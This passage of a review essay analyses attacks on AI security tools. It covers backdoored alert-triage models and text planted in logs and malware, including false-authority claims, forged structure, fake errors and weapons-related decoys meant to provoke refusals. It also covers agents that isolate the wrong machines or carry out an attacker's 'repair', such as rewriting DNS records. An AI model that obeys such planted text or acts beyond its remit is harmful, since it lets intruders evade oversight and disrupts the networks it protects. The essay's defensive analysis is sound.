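Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested open models without fine-tuning on 300 alerts, 54 of them from an attack. Separate agents gathered evidence, challenged the proposed verdict and made the final decision. With Qwen3.5 9B, another small model, the system caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts and raised one false alarm. With Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only five. The same Llama model had apparently flagged nearly everything in Karlsen and Eilertsen's test, so its tendency to flag or dismiss alerts seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

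Another weakness is that the alerts were made up. A real triage model may have to search several logs before it decides. The evidence it finds could outweigh a learned association with a name, or the search could give it more chances to encounter a trigger. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov later built a system that searches logs this way (*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, 2026), but they studied its accuracy rather than poisoning.

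Better evidence for a targeted failure comes from older intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic and don't generate text. In *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), a poisoned detector distinguished attacks from benign traffic when the trigger was absent, but passed attack traffic as benign when it was present. Poisoning only benign traffic from one device was enough to create a backdoor that also worked on traffic from other devices. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes backdoors that worked almost every time with very little poisoned data. It also reports that clean detectors often change their classification when someone alters the same features of the traffic, so a high success rate doesn't prove that poisoning was the cause. The clean Qwen model's 71% raises the same problem.

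Language models can learn to behave differently when a particular name appears, as the models that switched to German did. A triage model that fails only on Alice's alerts is therefore plausible, though Karlsen and Eilertsen haven't shown that they made one.

### How one user's alerts vanish in the average

Suppose poisoning makes a model fail only on Alice's alerts. In a test with 100 real threats, one of them from Alice's account, a clean model catches 99, including hers. The poisoned model misses the same threat as the clean model and also misses Alice's, so it catches 98. The overall share caught falls from 99% to 98%, while the share of Alice's threats caught falls from 100% to zero.

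A test of that size can't reliably detect the difference. A model that catches 98 of 100 threats could plausibly have a true detection rate from about 93% to 99%. Breaking the results down by user wouldn't help much either, because the team would see one missed alert from Alice and one from somebody else, with nothing to suggest that the first was deliberate.

The test would often include no threats from Alice. If each of the 100 threats is equally likely to come from any of 1,000 users, there is about a 90% chance that none comes from her. The clean and poisoned models would then get the same score. A larger test drawn from the same users would be more likely to include her, but her alerts would still make up only about a thousandth of the total.

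### Several alerts from one intruder

If a model misses each alert with probability *m*, and its misses are independent, it misses all *n* alerts from an intrusion with probability *mⁿ*. With a 10% miss rate and five alerts, that probability is one in 100,000.

A 10% miss rate is within the range that researchers have measured. In Rieger and colleagues' test, GPT-4o missed six of 104 real threats (6%) and GPT-4.1 missed 31 (30%). Tsegai and colleagues replayed a recorded four-day attack and had GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The best of five common methods dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the design with separate agents dismissed 3.1%.

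| Model | Misses one alert | Misses all five, if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Rieger and colleagues | 5.8% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Illustrative model | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| GPT-4.1, Rieger and colleagues | 29.8% | 1 in 425 |
| GPT-4.1, best common method, Tsegai and colleagues | 40.4% | 1 in 92 |
| Model with a perfect backdoor, trigger in all five alerts | 100% | Every time |

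A model's mistakes in alert triage are correlated. If they were independent, even a model that misses two alerts in five would rarely miss a whole series. All five of the common methods missed the same 26 attack alerts, whereas independent misses would have produced fewer than ten. Missing evidence is one likely reason, since 211 of the 602 misses came after the model's searches had returned no records. If a computer's logs are missing, every alert about that computer can lead to an empty search, and the misses will cluster in one intrusion.

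Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how often alert review left attacks on a simulated company network with no open alert. Two untampered Gemini models reviewed the alerts from a fairly simple detection system. They closed 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, which left 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert. A fuller system also raised alerts on the other accounts and devices that an attack touched. With that system, Gemini 4 closed 109 attack alerts, but each of the 127 detected attacks still had at least one alert open. On three new simulated networks, the model left four of 128 detected attacks with no open alert.

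So repeated alerts can protect a network even when the model makes many mistakes. A backdoor removes this protection only for alerts that contain the trigger. If three of the five alerts name Alice, the model still has its usual chance of catching the other two, and at a 10% miss rate the intruder escapes one time in 100. He escapes one time in ten if four alerts name her, and every time only if all five do. A username is therefore a less dependable trigger against a system like Canale's, where later alerts may name other accounts. It would work better for an insider who does everything from her own account.

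The harm also depends on whether every alert goes through the model. In Canale's fuller system, fixed rules sent enough serious alerts straight to analysts that 102 of the 127 detected attacks would have reached them whatever the model decided. A backdoored model could have hidden at most the other 25. Karlsen and Eilertsen's imagined team has no such rules, so its model could hide every detected attack.

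### Longer access, theft and sabotage

An intruder whose alerts never reach an analyst has more time to work undetected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in the cases Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days. For espionage the median was 122 days, and intruders using one family of malware stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Spies often chose network devices that can't run the usual monitoring software and so produce few alerts. A backdoor in a triage model could similarly keep analysts from noticing an intruder on a computer that the organization does monitor.

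A slow response to an alert can lead to theft, as happened at Capita, a British outsourcing company. *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), a statement from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes how an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file on 22 March 2023. A high-priority alert appeared within ten minutes. Capita aimed to respond within an hour but took 58 hours to isolate the computer, and by then the intruder had reached other parts of the network. On 29 and 30 March the intruder copied nearly a terabyte of data, including the personal information of 6.6 million people, and on 31 March deployed ransomware.

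Capita's problem was a shortage of people. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that nobody classified and escalated the alert properly, and that Capita apparently had only one analyst per shift. A poisoned model could cause the same failure in a fully staffed team. The delay could be much longer than 58 hours, because analysts would have no reason to reopen an alert the model had closed.

Sabotage can also follow months of quiet access. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, describes an attack on a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. Between March and July 2025, security software at the plant detected a likely attempt to steal login credentials. On 29 December, in cold, snowy weather, an attacker tried to wipe data from computers across the plant's network. The investigators couldn't fully confirm that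 the same attacker was behind both. CERT Polska (2026) later disclosed that the campaign had also targeted a second heat and power plant.

At the first plant, the security software blocked the data-wiping program. A backdoored triage model could have dismissed the earlier warning about stolen credentials, but the security software would still have blocked the program if it acted by itself. Dismissing alerts gives intruders time to prepare, but they still have to get past any defences that don't depend on the triage model.

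None of these accounts mentions a poisoned triage model. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and systemic failures. The incidents show what intruders can do when warnings go unanswered, and a working backdoor would let them choose which warnings the model dismisses.

### A record that says someone checked

Unanswered alerts show up in response-time figures. The ICO found that Capita's security team had fallen well below its response-time targets for at least six months before the attack, and a manager could have seen from those figures that something was wrong. A poisoned model that closed an alert within seconds would improve the figures, because the alert would count as reviewed and benign, with a response well within the target.

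An analyst who later looked into Alice's account might find a series of closed cases and conclude that colleagues had already checked her activity. If the team fine-tuned its next model on old verdicts, the false ones could teach that model to make the same mistakes. Karlsen and Eilertsen's models gave only a label, so their experiment doesn't show whether a poisoned model could also write a convincing explanation for each dismissal.

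The evidence needed to correct the record may not last. Kutscher warns that organizations that keep logs for the standard 90 days cannot tell how a long-hidden intruder first got in. If the case file outlasts the logs, an investigator who reopens the case will find the model's verdict but not the evidence that would show it was wrong.

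## Security tools misled by the evidence they read

An intruder can also use prompt injection to mislead an unaltered triage model. In security work, the intruder writes part of the evidence, so he can nearly always put text where the model will read it.

### Evidence that the intruder writes

A web server records each request it receives as a line in a log. The server fills in the time and the visitor's network address. The visitor supplies most of the rest, including the page requested, anything typed into a form, and the "user agent", a short text that identifies the browser. When a login fails, many systems also record the username that was tried. Nobody checks these entries before storing them, so if a visitor sets the user agent to an English sentence, the log will contain that sentence.

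Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied what happens when a model reads logs containing text planted by an attacker in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. They point out that an attacker who plants text on a web page has to hope that a model will retrieve the page, whereas a log records the attacker's request automatically. The same request can carry both the attack and the text meant for the model, and the attacker needs no password or access to the network to send it.

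A security team can't solve the problem by deleting the fields that visitors control, because those fields contain much of the evidence. In SQL injection, for example, a common attack, the intruder enters database commands where a website expects a name or a search term. Those commands appear in the log's request field, so a model that never saw the field would miss the attack. The model must therefore read the intruder's words and treat them only as evidence. Language models do this unreliably because they receive the analyst's question and the log as one stream of text.

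### The log experiment

Pandey and Bhujang generated artificial log entries modelled on two public research datasets. Each test used 200 entries, 120 malicious and 80 benign. The malicious ones included SQL injection, password guessing and attempts to run commands on the server. The researchers planted text in one randomly chosen field of every malicious entry, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then read the entries one at a time.

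They tried four kinds of planted text:

- a direct command to disregard earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, as if a senior member of the security team had already cleared the entry
- forged structure, which imitates the formatting around a log entry so that the planted text seems to come from outside it
- a command disguised as encoded data

The model had to label the entry, summarize it or recommend a response. The researchers tested each combination of text and task with no defence and with three simple defences. The first defence was a prompt that marked every field and warned that its contents were untrusted. The second used the same prompt with a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases, and the third used the same prompt but restricted the output to a few fixed options. With four kinds of text, three tasks and four defence settings, there were 48 conditions.

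The attack success rate is the share of the 120 malicious entries on which the attack worked. For labels, the attack worked if the model called the entry benign. For recommendations, it worked if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. For summaries, it worked if the summary accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or ended with a benign judgement that the log contradicted.

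| Task | Planted text | No defence | Warning prompt | Warning and filter | Warning and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
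| Recommendation | Direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Commands disguised as encoded data failed every time, so the table leaves them out.

The model recognized all 120 attacks when the planted text was a direct command, so it could evidently read these logs. The false claims of authority must therefore account for nearly all of the 68%. The model's ordinary error rate could explain the rest, but Pandey and Bhujang don't report how it labelled malicious entries without planted text.

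Adding more defences didn't always help. False authority succeeded on 15% of labels with the warning prompt alone and on 33% when the researchers also limited the output. The gap is larger than their estimated sampling error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Limiting the output can't prevent a false claim the model has already read from affecting its answer. That explains why the limit didn't help, but not why the attack succeeded more often. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when a model has fewer options, it is easier to shift its answer to "benign", but they didn't test this.

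The average success rate across all tasks and kinds of text fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed outputs. These averages make the defences look better than they are because they include attacks that hardly ever worked, which an attacker who had tried the four kinds of text would drop. With only the most successful text for each task, the average falls from 68% with no defence to 26% with the filter and 30% with fixed outputs. Pandey and Bhujang also don't report how the defences affected the 80 benign entries, so a defence might have lowered the success rate partly by making the model more likely to treat any entry as suspicious.

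### How a summary hides an attack

Forged structure corrupted 96% of summaries when there was no defence. Pandey and Bhujang counted none of those summaries as explicitly labelling the entry benign.

If a model labels a log entry "benign" when the entry contains database commands where a name should be, the label is wrong, and anyone who checks the entry can see that. A summary can mislead without saying anything false, because it has to leave most things out and the model selects what to include. For the same entry, the model might write that an outside visitor requested a product page and the server answered normally. Both statements may be true, but they give the analyst no reason to open the log, and software that looks for mistaken "benign" verdicts can't catch the omission because the summary contains no verdict.

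Restricting the model to a short list of approved sentences reduced the problem without removing it. The model could no longer write its own misleading account, but in 38% of cases the forged structure still led it to choose a sentence that played down the attack.

In the one corrupted summary that Pandey and Bhujang print, the model describes an obvious SQL injection as routine traffic and adds that the entry has been classified as benign. That looks like an explicit benign label, so the count of zero for such labels may be too low. Correcting it wouldn't change the 96%, which counts corrupted summaries of every kind.

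Summaries also weaken the protection a defender gets from having several chances to notice an intrusion. If false authority succeeds on 33% of labels and the results are independent, all five of an intruder's entries will get through about one time in 256. At 68%, it is about one time in seven. The intruder's true odds are probably better, since he can put the same text in every request, and text that has worked once may well work again. If the team instead asks for one summary of all five entries, he may need to succeed only once.

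The experiment can't show how likely that is, because the model processed each entry alone. In a real summary of several hundred entries, the other entries might contradict the planted text, or it might distort the whole summary.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o-mini is a small and now old model, and results of this kind go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang showed this with a simulated analyst calibrated to earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that, without a defence, direct commands would get 92% of malicious entries labelled benign, but the real model's figure was zero.

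Two studies have tested newer models on suspicious programs instead of logs. The problem is similar because a program contains readable text, such as product names and error messages, and an attacker can write anything there. Analysis tools extract this text and pass it to the model.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, added a false account of each program's purpose to 50 malicious Windows programs, without changing what the programs did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified 35 of the originals as malicious, but it classified 30 of those 35 as benign after the false accounts were added. Direct commands to the model changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign.

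OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on the same 35 programs. Neither called any of them benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 below "malicious" and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 below it, usually as "suspicious". A lower rating can still help an attacker, since analysts often start with the most serious cases. However, Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs using only Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine programs "suspicious" both before and after the change, so the cover story probably lowered fewer than 25 of its ratings.

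A developer can train a model to ignore commands that appear inside a file, but a cover story contains no commands and misleads the model with false evidence. When Choi and colleagues warned Gemini that text inside a program could come from an attacker and needed checking, benign verdicts fell from 29 of 35, in a repeat of the original test, to 15. The cover story was also less effective when it fitted the program badly. On Linux malware, which behaves differently, it turned 16 of 40 Gemini verdicts benign.

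Gemini 2.5 Pro is the oldest of the three models, and Google has since released Gemini 4. The other two models' better results are encouraging, but one study of 35 programs can't show whether newer models resist cover stories in general or only the one tested.

Results varied even more in *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each examined 20 harmless programs written for the study. When the programs contained planted text calling for an unsafe action, the models proposed that action in 35 of 40 cases. They never proposed it for clean versions of the programs. Presenting the programs' contents strictly as data reduced the number to 15. In a later test with three widely used analysis tools, the planted text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but they never proposed the action.

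An earlier, larger study by Santos-Grueiro, with 11,520 calls to four models, also found little effect. Without special protections, planted content made the intended error 3.9 percentage points more common, with a margin of error that included zero. The same general method can therefore succeed nearly always or hardly ever, depending on the wording, the task and how the tool presents the text. A buyer can't learn much about a particular product from a published success rate for the model inside it.

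### One planted text that looks like three pieces of evidence

Santos-Grueiro also found that several tools can seem to agree when they are all repeating one sentence that the attacker wrote. Analysts often run several tools on the same program, and each tool may display the same planted text in a different form. This problem can arise even when the model obeys only the analyst.

In the experiment, the models drafted reports from the combined output of three tools, and a rule accepted a claim only if enough records supported it. The rule accepted a false claim about the program in all 32 drafts. When the models worked from one tool's output at a time, the rule accepted no false claims. Santos-Grueiro then changed the rule so that records from the same origin counted only once. The revised rule rejected all 32 false claims and still accepted all 32 true ones used for comparison.

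The same thing could happen with logs, though the study didn't test them. A single web request may leave entries in the firewall, web server and application logs. If the intruder's text appears in all three, a model might present them as independent sources that support his story.

### Commands and false assurances in real malware

Some malware authors have started adding text meant to influence automated analysis by AI tools. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes four families of such malware. Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, collected 84 samples of them between January 2025 and July 2026.

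The earliest, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment assuring AI models that the file is harmless and needs no analysis. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so adding one takes almost no effort and cannot break the script. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. The copying shows that attackers expect AI tools to read their files, but it is weak evidence that the comment works, because people will copy something this easy on the chance that it might.

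In laboratory tests, according to Fetterman, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. An attacker couldn't depend on that rate, but it makes an attempt worthwhile because adding a line of text takes so little effort.

The Skynet sample contained a direct command to forget all earlier instructions and report that the file was clean. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded it in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a half-finished program that set up resources it never used and displayed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere. When Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored the command and continued the analysis.

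The test covered only two models, but its result fits the later experiments, in which direct commands never changed a malicious verdict to benign. The author's purpose is unknown. He may have meant the command seriously, been curious, or been joking.

### Fake errors in macOS.Gaslight

A year later, a more capable program called macOS.Gaslight used a different method. It steals browser data and saved passwords from Apple computers and lets its operator run commands on them. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links it with high confidence to North Korea, partly because Apple's malware scanner detects it with a family of rules that the researchers associate with North Korean activity. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and an Apple security update drew attention to it in early June.

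The program contains 38 fake system messages. Some are false reports that the session has expired, that memory or disk space has run out, or that operations keep failing, and others are false warnings about security flaws. The messages also imitate the formatting that an AI analysis tool might use to separate its instructions from the file it is examining. SentinelLABS concludes that they are meant to make the tool stop early, shorten its analysis or refuse to continue.

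Unlike Skynet, this is real, working malware. It is unknown whether its fake messages have ever stopped an AI tool, and SentinelLABS reports no test of them. No static scanner on VirusTotal flagged the file when the researchers checked on 23 June, but this is not evidence that the messages work. Such scanners compare a file with known patterns of malicious code, so a false report of a full disk would not affect them.

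There is some reason to take the method seriously, because it is a form of forged structure, which damaged GPT-4o-mini's summaries far more than direct commands did. Analysis tools also encounter genuine errors all the time, so a report that the session has expired is more believable than an order to declare malware safe. But the attacker has to guess what a particular tool's messages look like, and 38 fake messages in one file are easy to notice for anyone who reads the text.

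### Text meant to provoke a refusal

In June 2026, researchers found another approach in a campaign called Hades, which spread malware through packages, the ready-made code that programmers download and build into their own software. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of one malicious file. The file opens with a long comment that contains fake system instructions and material about biological and nuclear weapons, and the malicious code follows.

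The attacker hopes these instructions will make the model refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code, because developers train models to refuse requests for help with such weapons. Training a model to ignore commands in files may therefore not be enough, since the attack relies on the model applying a legitimate safety rule in the wrong situation, not on it obeying the commands.

The public evidence that the method works is one anecdote. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that a user on X asked Anthropic's Fable to scan the file, and the service paused the chat. The article calls this unscientific and says purpose-built scanners are likely to be better configured. The anecdote shows that the text can interrupt an ordinary chat, but not that any scanner let the malware through.

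It is also unclear who was responsible. A criminal group called TeamPCP had carried out earlier attacks in the same series. But the code for the worm used in them leaked, and anyone could have used it from 12 May onwards, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026).

By late August UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, had used the same idea against a target in Ukraine. ESET, a Slovak security company, found a decoy request for help with a nuclear weapon in the group's script, which was meant to install a program that downloads further malware. ESET takes the decoy as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but it doesn't identify any tool that the decoy stopped.

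ESET also describes cruder variants. The main file of one malicious package repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach the limit of how much text it can read at once before it got to the malicious part.

### What happens to a file without a verdict

The harm from a refusal depends less on the model than on how the rest of the system handles it. Suppose a company scans every package before its programmers can use it. If the scanner blocks only files that the model flags as malicious, a refusal has the same effect as a clean verdict and the malware gets in. If the scanner also holds files that received no verdict, an attacker who causes a refusal draws attention to the malicious file.

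The security firm Socket, which wrote the analysis that Schneier quotes, stresses that conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns and watching what the code does when it runs, still catch this malware. The text mainly threatens systems that ask a language model first and rely on its answer. ESET therefore recommends that no single model be able to declare code safe, and that a missing answer trigger further checks.

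Those checks take time, however, and many security teams already leave a large share of their alerts uninvestigated. An attacker could fill the queue for human review by putting text that provokes refusals into hundreds of harmless files. This would work even against a scanner that correctly holds every file it can't judge, though apparently no known campaign has tried it.

Planted text can give the attacker away, because ordinary software has little reason to assure an AI model that it is harmless. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes treated the cover stories in Choi and colleagues' experiment as suspicious for this reason, and Talos searches for such language to find new malware. In earlier research that Santos-Grueiro describes, however, attackers who adapted their wording got past a trained filter in 13 of 20 cases, so Fetterman may be too optimistic in arguing that the text is always detectable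 because it has to be in plain language. A cover story is even harder to filter, because it can read much like the descriptions in legitimate software.

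## When a security model acts on a wrong conclusion

A triage model that dismisses a real alert leaves the network unchanged, with the intruder still inside. Some security agents can also change the network by isolating a computer from it, disabling an employee's account, blocking a web address or altering a server's settings. Many teams in Kohgadai's survey already let AI take some actions without waiting for a person.

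When a model can isolate machines, a false alarm can also do damage by cutting off a machine that people depend on, whereas a false alarm from a model that only sorts alerts just takes up some of an analyst's time. If a hospital's agent isolates the server that delivers blood-test results, doctors lose those results until somebody reconnects it, even if there was never an intruder.

An extortionist or saboteur may want a security agent to detect an intrusion on a healthy system and shut the system down, whereas a thief wants the agent to miss a real intrusion. The extortionist or saboteur wouldn't need access to the system, only a way to feed the agent false evidence.

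### When isolating a machine is worth the risk

Suppose an intruder controls a machine with probability *p*. Isolating the machine causes a loss *C* if it is healthy and prevents a loss *B* if it is compromised. Isolation therefore reduces the expected loss when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

In a hypothetical example, isolating a healthy office laptop might cost $200 in lost work, while isolating a compromised one might prevent $20,000 of damage. Isolation is worthwhile if the probability of compromise is above about 1%. For a hospital server, the figures might be $100,000 and $400,000, which raises the threshold to 20%. If only one in ten of an agent's suspicions is correct, letting it isolate machines would help on the laptops but do net harm on the server.

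The calculation treats each machine separately, but an attacker may target many at once. If planted evidence can get one laptop isolated, which costs the company $200, the same evidence might get 500 isolated on the same morning, and a company with no working laptops loses far more than 500 times $200.

### Overreaction in simulated incidents

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a simulator that tests how well models choose what to shut down. Each incident begins with a phishing email. The attacker then uses stolen passwords, spreads to other machines, reaches the data and tries to take it. A language model plays the attacker, choosing among the moves the simulator allows.

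The model under test plays the defender. It can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a domain or reset an account, and it finishes by filing a report. It has 15 steps, and the attack continues while the model investigates. Evidence carries a trust label (untrusted, corroborated or verified) based on its source. Every scenario also contains planted text meant to steer the defender.

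Barnes tested four unaltered models on 40 incidents each. In the results, "containment" means isolating a machine, blocking a domain or resetting an account. The third column can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong target | Wrong target, as a share of incidents with any containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
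| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

An incident counts if the model contained even one wrong target, even if it also contained several right ones. Across individual actions, the models made roughly four wrong containments for every ten right ones.

Barnes gives no separate figure for how often the models contained a correct target, but reports that all four correctly identified the real threat whenever they acted. If they also contained it each time, the first column is also the success rate. They may not have, though. A small model that Barnes trained on the simulator contained something in 75% of incidents but a correct target in only 47.5%.

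Barnes concludes that the models can detect threats but lack restraint, and rates Sonnet 4.5 the best of the four on restraint because it waited longest and contained wrong targets least often. Much of that advantage comes from not acting. Every incident involved a real attack, but Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of the 40. It contained a wrong target in 18 of the 25 incidents where it acted, and GPT-5.2 did so in 33 of 40. With so few incidents, that difference could easily be chance. The simulator's scoring makes inaction look better than it is because it deducts points for wrong containment but not for letting the attack continue.

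GPT-5.2's haste also has an advantage. In the example Barnes prints, GPT-5.2 began containment before the attacker had spread to other machines, whereas Sonnet 4.5 gathered evidence until step 11. On a network of laptops, GPT-5.2's behaviour might well do less harm than Sonnet 4.5's.

The models' limited checking is harder to defend. They looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. Barnes hasn't analysed whether the trust labels affected the models' choices. During development, models were less likely to act when the evidence lacked realistic labels and origins, so the labels may have made them more likely to act but no more careful.

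The simulator includes no periods without an attack, so it can't measure how often these models would shut down part of a network that nobody had attacked, which is the mistake that would matter most to a team with thousands of false alerts a month.

### How much of the damage came from planted text

A model can isolate a healthy machine because it acts too soon or because someone planted text that misled it. Barnes measured the second cause by counting incidents in which the defending model used a tool on a domain, machine or other target that only the planted text had named. Obvious commands to the model worked 0% to 7% of the time. Text written to fit the incident worked best, at 25% for GPT-5.2, 20% for Sonnet 4.5 and 15% for the other two models. Complex or multilingual text worked 0% to 10% of the time. Direct commands were also less effective than believable falsehoods when models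 labelled and summarized logs.

Even if every one of these manipulations led to a wrong containment, they would explain less than half of the incidents in which each model acted against a wrong target, so most of the damage probably came from the models overreacting without being manipulated.

The count is rough. It would miss a case where planted text persuaded a model to isolate a healthy server that also appeared in the ordinary logs, and it could include a case where a model merely took the sensible step of searching the logs for a domain from the planted text. Running each incident with and without the planted text would show which actions the text caused.

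An attacker can't choose which machines a hasty model will shut down, but he may not need to if he only wants to cause disruption. If the model disrupts a healthy machine in four out of five incidents, he could launch a small real attack and let the model's response cause further disruption.

### Agents that carry out the attacker's repair

Shutting down a healthy machine is easy to notice. An agent that repairs systems can do damage that is harder to notice, because a repair may leave everything running but easier to break into.

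Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, studied agents that keep IT systems working. When a website starts to fail, such an agent reads the logs and performance data, diagnoses the fault, and proposes or carries out a repair. The researchers caused errors on the sites they attacked to get their own text into the logs. The text gave a believable but false explanation of the errors and suggested a "repair" that would weaken the system. The burst of errors could also trigger the alert that started the agent. An attacker needs no account on the system and no inside knowledge of it.

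The researchers tested a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site, all isolated from real users. They combined these with two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs: adding an untrustworthy source of software, going back to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

The attack success rate, which averaged 90%, is the share of these 180 trials in which the agent settled on the attacker's repair, whether or not the repair was then carried out. A third model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 20 of its judgements by hand.

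The success rate ranged from 97% on the social network to 82% on the hotel site, where the only records an outsider could influence garbled the planted text. GPT-4o accepted the false repair in 96% of trials and the newer GPT-4.1 in 84%. Both models are now old, and the gap between them suggests current models may resist the attack better. But a rate far below 84% would still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

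For comparison, the researchers planted ten standard prompt injections, which tell the model to abandon its task. None worked, even in the combination that had been easiest to attack, and in about half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. The false diagnosis succeeds because it doesn't try to change the agent's task, which is to find a cause and a repair, and the log appears to supply both. Commercial prompt-injection detectors from Microsoft and Meta consistently missed the false diagnosis.

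### Replacing what outsiders write

Pasquini and colleagues also built a filter that replaces outsiders' words with neutral placeholders before the agent reads them. To find where an outsider could plant text, the defender sends a harmless marker word through every public entry point before the agent goes into service, then looks for it in the logs and performance data. The filter learns the format of the records where the marker appears and replaces the outsider's text in later records of that kind. The same words always get the same placeholder, so the agent can still detect repeated entries. Human staff can still read the original.

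The three sites needed 84, 12 and 132 record formats. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the filter in place, none succeeded. They report that the agents still diagnosed ordinary faults almost as well as they did without it.

The filter protects only the entry points that the defender found, can work poorly on records that have no regular format, and does not protect against an attacker who has tampered with the agent's tools.

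Whether the filter removes information the agent needs also depends on the job. An agent diagnosing a slow website seldom needs to know what a visitor typed, but a security agent often does, for example when investigating SQL injection. The attack would therefore probably transfer to security work more easily than the filter would. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against AI tools in security operations centres as well, though they didn't test this.

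### Blocked requests that still did damage

In August 2026 the start-up Tenet Security demonstrated a similar attack, called GhostJacking, on widely used commercial services. In one demonstration, a firewall from the internet company Cloudflare blocked a malicious request and logged its text word for word. An analyst then asked an AI agent to review the event. The agent mistook the text for a security finding and tried to fix the issue by changing the organization's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail programs which server to contact. The new records pointed to the attacker's server, and the agent reported the issue as resolved.

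SecurityWeek quotes Tenet's summary: "Every request had already been blocked. The domain was taken over anyway." Analysts can normally stop worrying about a request once it has been blocked, but these requests caused damage only because someone followed them up.

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that the technique worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Cloudflare's recommended settings. If that means ten runs, the true rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%.

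Tenet also attacked agents connected to two monitoring services, Datadog and Sentry. In the Datadog attack, a crafted alert led a coding agent to run commands and expose cloud passwords. In the Sentry attack, planted text influenced a repair that one AI system wrote and another then trusted. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* stresses that these were all controlled laboratory tests and that nobody has confirmed an attack of this kind on a working system. PointGuard AI, which sells protection for agents, has little reason to understate the danger.

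The harm depended on what the agent was allowed to do. According to SC Media, the agent in Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration had permission to change settings as well as read them. With read-only access, it could have recommended the same change, but someone else would have had to make it.

### Poisoned models with the power to act

Barnes, Pasquini and colleagues, and Tenet all worked with unaltered models. Karlsen and Eilertsen poisoned theirs, but those models only labelled alerts. Any claim about what a poisoned model would do inside an automated response system is therefore a projection. Hu and colleagues came closest to testing this. Their backdoor made agents run a command the attacker chose, but those agents were doing general computer work, not responding to intrusions.

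If the trigger appeared, a response agent with a backdoor could leave an intruder's machine connected or isolate a healthy one. Pasquini and colleagues' filter would help only if the trigger were in text that the filter replaces. Limits on the agent's actions would help in both cases, provided that something other than the model enforces them.

### Limits on automated action and what they cost

IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends that agents which read logs and alerts be unable to change anything, that each have its own identity with as few permissions as possible, and that a person approve high-impact actions. Restrictions like these slow the response to real attacks as well as false ones. Barnes measured delay in simulator steps, which don't convert into minutes, so the delay on a working network mostly has to be estimated.

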